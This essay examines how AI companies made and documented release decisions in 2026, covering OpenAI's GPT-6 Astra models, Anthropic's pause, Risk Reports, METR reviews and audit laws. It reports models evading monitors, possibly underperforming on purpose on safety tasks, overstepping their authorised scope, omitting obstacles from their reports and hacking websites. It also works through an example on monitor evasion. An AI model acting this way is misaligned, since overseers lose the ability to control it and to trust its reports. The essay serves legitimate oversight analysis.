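OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes it as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to trick into helping attackers. The company also disclosed that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, but released it anyway.

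Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes an OpenAI employee who works on monitoring and was "very worried" that the model was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the model had gone through the usual testing with the government, which asked for no changes. The LessWrong post *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports this and doubts that the government's testers understood what they were looking at. It is hard to give the lack of requested changes much weight either way without knowing what the government tested.

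In this case, the threshold required OpenAI to have strong safeguards before launch, but OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, a few hours after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. The company was due to hold its annual developer conference the next day (CNA, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*, 2026). It had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but decided that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

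Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. According to Ray, the model was willing to go beyond a request without asking for further directions.

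Overstepping and failing to admit it make each other worse. If an agent oversteps in 2% of tasks and admits it 90% of the time, its user will be unaware of the problem in 2 tasks out of 1,000. If a new version oversteps in 4% of tasks and admits it only 70% of the time, that number rises to 12, a sixfold increase even though the rate of overstepping has doubled.

This would have mattered especially for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose main improvement was supposed to be in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). People who leave an agent alone for hours depend on its report to find out what happened.

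Neither fault is one of the dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework tracks. The framework may still have been relevant, since a successor to GPT-6 Astra would probably be Critical too, and OpenAI says safeguards for Critical models must also protect against unauthorised actions. The decision fits the 2025 promise to let deception block a launch. It was also easier than the decision about GPT-4o, because this time the warning came from tests rather than a feeling that something was off.

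The cancellation was probably less disruptive, too, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and missed only an improvement. OpenAI also did not drop the whole 6.1 line. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) covers a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, so most users faced a delay of only a few weeks. This shows that OpenAI will stop a launch over a model's behaviour when a replacement is close, but not that it would do so if it meant falling behind.

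### GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two points

The replacement seems to have been better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, and scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

The new models had mixed results on honest reporting. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had held up their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the name "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, but those instructions presumably do not help a business that runs the model in its own software.

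OpenAI cancelled one model partly for misreporting its work, then released another that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of reporting. The two decisions may well be consistent, because failing to mention a missing file is less serious than concealing a break-in, the new model had improved on scope, and there was a partial remedy. But an outsider would need GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests to know whether OpenAI had applied the same standard to both models.

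An outside test led OpenAI to change the model's safeguards shortly before launch. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, received early access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. An early variant of the model, tested with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied a new variant, which refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds that the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. The fault would therefore have mattered only if someone got past the filters, which is when the model's own refusals are needed.

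In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the High level for AI that improves itself. He already thought GPT-6 Astra was badly aligned, and he argues that similar alignment scores for the new model mean OpenAI is "losing ground", because as models become more capable, they face harder situations and tests become more misleading. OpenAI found that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests, which supports his point about tests.

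There is a further problem with taking the last model as the standard. Suppose each release misbehaves 5% more often than the one before, a difference too small for the tests to detect. After ten releases, the rate is

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

times the original, even though every model looked about as good as its predecessor. A fixed limit on the rate would catch this, provided that the company kept at least some of its tests unchanged.

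### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

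The pause resulted from how Anthropic had chosen to release its models. If the public and restricted versions are the same model with different safeguards, a weak filter gives everyone something close to the restricted version. Each gain in capability then requires a better filter, and by November the filters had not improved enough.

Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next-generation model, to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

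Training can start in January, or later if Anthropic is not yet satisfied with its progress. Releases can resume when Anthropic judges the classifiers good enough, and it has set no date for that. Outsiders may be able to see more of the evidence than before, because evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside the company with access like an employee's. Johnson does not report that they can prevent a release.

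Many safety advocates were already hostile to Anthropic. Several prominent researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. The pause does little to address their concerns. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days.

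The opposite objection is that the pause goes too far, because customers lose access to better models, including for defence against hackers, while competitors carry on. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks earlier. Amodei partly agrees, since he considers a complete halt to AI development unrealistic and undesirable. He suggests addressing the problem of competitors through new legislation, which could let a federal centre, rather than companies like his own, decide when developers must pause training.

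Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence of the financial cost of caution, but it counts against the idea that shareholders always punish it.

### What decided each case

| Decision | Evidence that counted most | Rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the GPT-4o update | Test scores and users' ratings | Judgement |
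| Withdraw it | Early use and feedback | Judgement |
| Restrict Claude Mythos Preview | Ability to find and exploit flaws | Judgement, beyond what the policy required |
| Delay, then release GPT-6 Astra | Tests of hacking ability and safeguards | Written threshold, then judgement |
| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra | Two tests of behaviour | Mostly judgement |
| Release GPT-6.2 Astra | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra | Written thresholds, then judgement |
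| Pause Anthropic's releases | Weakness of misuse filters | Judgement |

Written thresholds determined whether a model needed stronger safeguards, and people then judged whether those safeguards were good enough. In 2026 their judgements were mostly more cautious than the rules required. This supports leaving companies some discretion, but the GPT-4o launch was also a result of that discretion. The companies also described the remaining danger in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, for instance, called the chance of a catastrophe from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible", which cannot be used to calculate an expected loss.

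Harm to particular groups was a small part of the stated reasons for these decisions. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Its safety summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions users under 18 in the last sentence on the test results, which reports that the model applies limits for them more consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on minors and mental health, so the company did test for these harms, but it gave cyber risk as the reason for the delay. Jain's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra concerned how the model behaved towards any user.

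None of the companies gave dignity as a reason for its decisions, though a model that misreports its work denies its user the facts needed to object. Legitimacy came up mainly in Amodei's proposal for a federal body. Until such a body exists, the companies are asking the public to trust them to stop when they should, and these cases give some reason to do so.

It is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, because it includes only cases that became public. The GPT-4o failure was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT, Anthropic had to explain Mythos Preview to its partners, and the press reported the end of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it. Outsiders have nothing to study when a company quietly drops a model, or launches one over its staff's objections without obvious harm. All seven decisions also come from two companies. Even the main lesson of the GPT-4o case, that OpenAI should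 have listened to its testers, depends on how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

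## Records of the decision and who can check them

When a release attracts no press attention, outsiders who want to judge it depend on what the organisation wrote down. A good record would let someone who took no part in the decision reconstruct what the options were, what the evidence showed, which rule applied, and who decided and why.

### System cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document to go with each trained model, stating its intended uses and breaking down its test results by group. A year later, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues) set out a process for auditing a system inside a company before launch. The auditors define the scope, map the system and the people involved, collect design documents, test the system, and then weigh the remaining risks. Their file could show a later reader how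 the company made its launch decision, but the company did not have to publish anything.

System cards grew out of model cards and now help justify a release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the stronger ones, a reader can follow the reasoning from a tested capability to a threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the decision. The weaker ones give a polished conclusion without enough detail about the rule or test conditions behind it.

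Meta's report on its Muse Spark model is one of the stronger records of a release decision. Meta judged that the model's abilities in chemistry and biology were probably high-risk before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with them in place. Readers can see that the release depended on the safeguards and can ask how well Meta tested them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o rated the model "medium" overall because persuasion, the highest-scoring category, was medium. Samadi warns that people may remember such a label and forget the tests that produced it.

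A reader may also need several documents to check a decision. In its short model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but it defines those levels in a separate report and explains the methods in a third document. Someone who reads all three still sees only the evidence the company selected, and mostly the reasons for releasing the model.

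### How a safety case works

A safety case is easier to challenge because it breaks the reasoning into claims, each with its own support. This small example concerns an AI model that does research inside a company:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model could not sabotage safety research without staff noticing |
| Argument | Sabotage would take about 20 suspicious actions, and a monitor would catch at least one |
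| Evidence | The monitor caught 20% of such actions in tests |
| Doubt | The monitor may not see all of the model's work |

If the monitor catches each action independently, the chance that it misses all 20 is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that someone has switched off the logging where the model works. The chance of missing everything rises to

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.012) ≈ 11%

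The doubt about the logging matters far more than the monitor's score, so a reviewer should check the logging first. If the doubt isn't written down, the reviewer might spend that time repeating the tests.

The misalignment section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, and lists limitations separately. Misalignment here means AI behaviour that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a plan without revealing it in their written reasoning.

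In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the claims one at a time. He accepts the first for now but points out, as Anthropic concedes, that many of the others would fail if it were false. He rejects the claim that the company has considered enough threats, because its answers to eight listed dangers reveal little about unlisted ones. He also doubts that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records.

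The structure lets Mowshowitz state exactly where he disagrees. He still finds several sub-claims hard to assess from outside, because they depend on Anthropic's experience training its own models.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their reviewers

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the company's current policy. It covers models used only internally and rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", arguing that the risks are low and that staying at the frontier lets it do beneficial things. It gives no figures for the risks or the benefits, so readers who dispute this conclusion cannot redo the calculation.

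For automated research, the rating of "very low" depended mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. Its most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that every respondent could have chosen this answer while the real risk was anywhere from 0% to 50%.

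Anthropic asked the five employees who first gave a higher answer to clarify, but not those who had given the reassuring answer. Even without any pressure, following up with only one group corrects mistakes in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote in its published report that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

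METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating research in an important field. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it released the model. The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion without showing that the company had good enough grounds for it at the time. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May, after Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

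In August Anthropic corrected a different part of the February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's biological weapons filters had not covered contractors who rate and test its models. Over eleven months, about 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges without the filters. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging. Anthropic now assesses the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low.

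To look for misuse, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts to estimate how many cases Claude had missed.

METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the February report, but a reviewer who relied only on the report would probably have missed the problem anyway, because it did not cover the contractors' platforms at all. Reviewers need to be able to look for things the company left out.

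The August report also includes an unusual dissent, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. Claude called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had completely redacted an important incident. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk level for misalignment. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Readers would still need the arguments on both sides of the staff disagreement to judge who was right.

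### More access, more redaction

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The evidence used in these reviews has varied a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. About two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal data.

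| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, a private supplement and earlier answers | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| August report, misalignment | The internal report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
| Speed of AI research, November | Extensive internal data | Redaction | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

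Anthropic had less reason to redact the earlier reviews because METR had seen less. Readers of the October review can see all of METR's findings, but METR based them on a document that Anthropic wrote. The November assessment had a much better basis, but readers have to take more of it on trust. This is a drawback because METR found that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

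METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, describe what kinds were missing and state its overall conclusions freely. The public version was still useful. Cotra (2026) used it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to conclude that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for automated research. She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the full text. Four days later, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company had already warned that it might meet it soon, so this was not a blind test of the public version.

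### Canada's scoring system for government decisions

Public agencies more often use impact assessments, which they write before introducing a system. Since 2020 Canada has required most federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate decisions about people. Staff answer roughly 100 questions. Some add points for risk, based on whether the decision affects someone's liberty or income and whether its effects are reversible. Others give credit for precautions, such as consultation, checks for bias and a way to appeal.

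The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine one of four levels. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, its risk score falls by 15%. These were the levels and some of the duties under the 2023 version of the government's directive:

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who decides | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little, brief | System may decide alone | None |
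| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

A system with a risk score of 56% would be at level III. Enough precautions would lower its score to about 48%, which is level II, where the department could let it decide without a person. A department can therefore avoid human review by taking other precautions, even though the effect on someone wrongly refused may be just as serious.

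Departments must publish their assessments, so an outsider can recompute the score and see which duties follow from it. Most system cards don't let outsiders check this much. But the team that wants to launch the system usually answers the assessment's questions, and the score does not show whether the department should have automated the decision.

Another weakness is that few systems have a public assessment. In 2024, a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when fewer than 20 assessments were public. Many of the tools were trials or did not make decisions about people, so they may not have needed an assessment. Without a public list of exempt systems, people outside government cannot tell how many departments ignored the rule.

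The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and some private companies such as lenders, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment does not produce a score that determines their duties. They send the result to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

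These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for this class of system to 2 December 2027. Until then, a city council with a fraud-scoring tool may still need a data protection assessment, but it can delay the assessment designed for AI.

### What happened when New York City required audits

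New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the best tests of whether publication requirements work. Since July 2023, employers using certain automated hiring tools have needed an independent bias audit done within the past year. They must publish a summary, including the impact ratios, and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The true compliance rate is unknown because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. The 18 reports would mean about 5% compliance if all 391 employers used such tools, but 45% if only 40 did. The title refers to the fact that a missing report may mean either that the employer broke the law or that the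 law did not apply. An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants who don't know that software rejected them can't complain about it, and when auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right department.

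Voluntary disclosure by AI companies has also been uneven. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and the set of companies. The spread within the 2025 edition is better evidence. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so a company can disclose much more than its competitors do. However, the index scores disclosure, so a company could earn points for openly describing a poor decision.

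### Auditing frontier developers

Several proposals would give outsiders a larger role. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could detect a company trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level for frontier developers in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

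In September 2026 at the White House, six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord creates no binding rules.

Anthropic went further in October and began giving METR staff employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR had wanted the veto removed since its review of the February report.

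Even an auditor with good access can't see everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that internal teams know most about how a system works, while outside researchers and users may see failures that never occur in controlled tests. An auditor working inside Anthropic might never hear about a small business whose account a filter wrongly suspended.

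Auditors also need a standard to judge against, as Amsterdam found when its fairness measures conflicted. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a similar dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica judged the tool by its false positive rates, while the tool's developer judged it by whether a given score meant the same risk for each group.

This problem is worse in frontier safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses and publish as much evidence as they can, which would also let other scientists tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. This is probably the right priority for now, but a release decision cannot always wait for an open-ended investigation. Meanwhile, auditors with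 a narrower task can check facts, such as whether the filters ran on all the traffic they were meant to cover.

Making evaluators independent is harder than giving them access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator who works in a developer's offices, on its computers, depends on its goodwill to keep working there. If the company also chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may lose the next contract by writing a harsh report. A public body could reduce this pressure by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the auditors itself.

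### What the law requires of frontier developers

The EU Code of Practice has the most demanding requirements for records. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) rewrites them as commitments a company could adopt. The company would write a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market, and update the report when the risks change materially. It would usually reassess its most capable model at least every six months and give independent evaluators access, unless the model was similar to or safer than one it had already assessed. The company would send the full report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, so the regulator may be the only one able to reconstruct the decision.

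Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators can examine it later even if the public version has little detail.

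New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

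The leading companies release several models a year, so an annual audit will come too late to influence most launches. Auditors can still check whether a company followed its own framework, but they would have little to report if the framework were vague. New York City's hiring law had a similar problem because employers could interpret it for themselves.

### The case against disclosure

Some details, such as a list of the requests that get past a biological weapons filter, would help attackers if published. Anthropic redacts text that would increase the risk of misuse, and also commercially sensitive text if it thinks the public benefit is too small to justify publishing it. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold specific details, but seldom a reason to withhold the fact that a weakness existed. Commercial redactions are harder to judge, because the company weighs the public's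 benefit against its own costs.

The redactions to METR's November assessment show how the two reasons for withholding information can overlap. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which would protect its lead and might also reduce the danger of a race. An outside reviewer who has seen the full text can report whether the redactions change the conclusion, as METR did. But Cotra warns that too much secrecy stops competitors from copying each other's good safety methods, because they learn about them mainly from public documents.

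Lawyers may also worry that employees will stop writing down that a model is unsafe, because a victim's lawyer would seek those memos if the company released it. The record would then make the decision look better than it was. People can also avoid a damaging record by leaving advice in draft, as happened in Robodebt with a law firm's advice against the scheme's method. One remedy is to protect honest analysis without hiding facts. For example, American law keeps federal crash investigators' conclusions about the cause of an accident out of civil trials but allows the use of facts they gathered. Courts could also treat a missing record as evidence against the organisation that should have kept it.

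The complaint about box-ticking has the most evidence. New York City's law produced few reports, and a long report can be nearly as unhelpful as a missing one. Mowshowitz counts 186 pages in Anthropic's August report. He had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it could have withheld. Filling in a form is box-ticking when the answers can't change what happens next. Canada's assessment avoids this in principle, because a higher score triggers further duties.

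### What a complete record would hold

| Item | What is public now |
|---|---|
| The exact system, its version and its safeguards | Often, though tests may cover an earlier version |
| Test results, including failures and subgroups | Partly |
| The rule or threshold applied | Usually for catastrophic risks, seldom for other harms |
| The remaining risk and how uncertain it is | Mostly in words |
| Who made the decision, and when | The role, but seldom the person or date |
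| The options rejected, with the evidence for each | No full comparison |
| Dissent, with the names or roles of those who objected and the reply | Fragments, as in Anthropic's August report |
| Conditions for restricting or withdrawing the system | No specific limits set before release |
| Later corrections | Sometimes |

None of the system cards, safety cases or Risk Reports discussed here contains a full comparison of the rejected options, a complete account of staff dissent, or measurable conditions for withdrawing the system. Without the comparison, readers cannot tell whether restricted access would have kept most of the benefit. An account of dissent could omit names if staff fear retaliation, provided an auditor can check who objected and what happened to the objection.

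Conditions for withdrawal would probably take the least work to add. In OpenAI's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4, the actual rate of one kind of misbehaviour was about 21 times the predicted rate. If the release record had required a review whenever a rate reached ten times the prediction, this result would have triggered one automatically.
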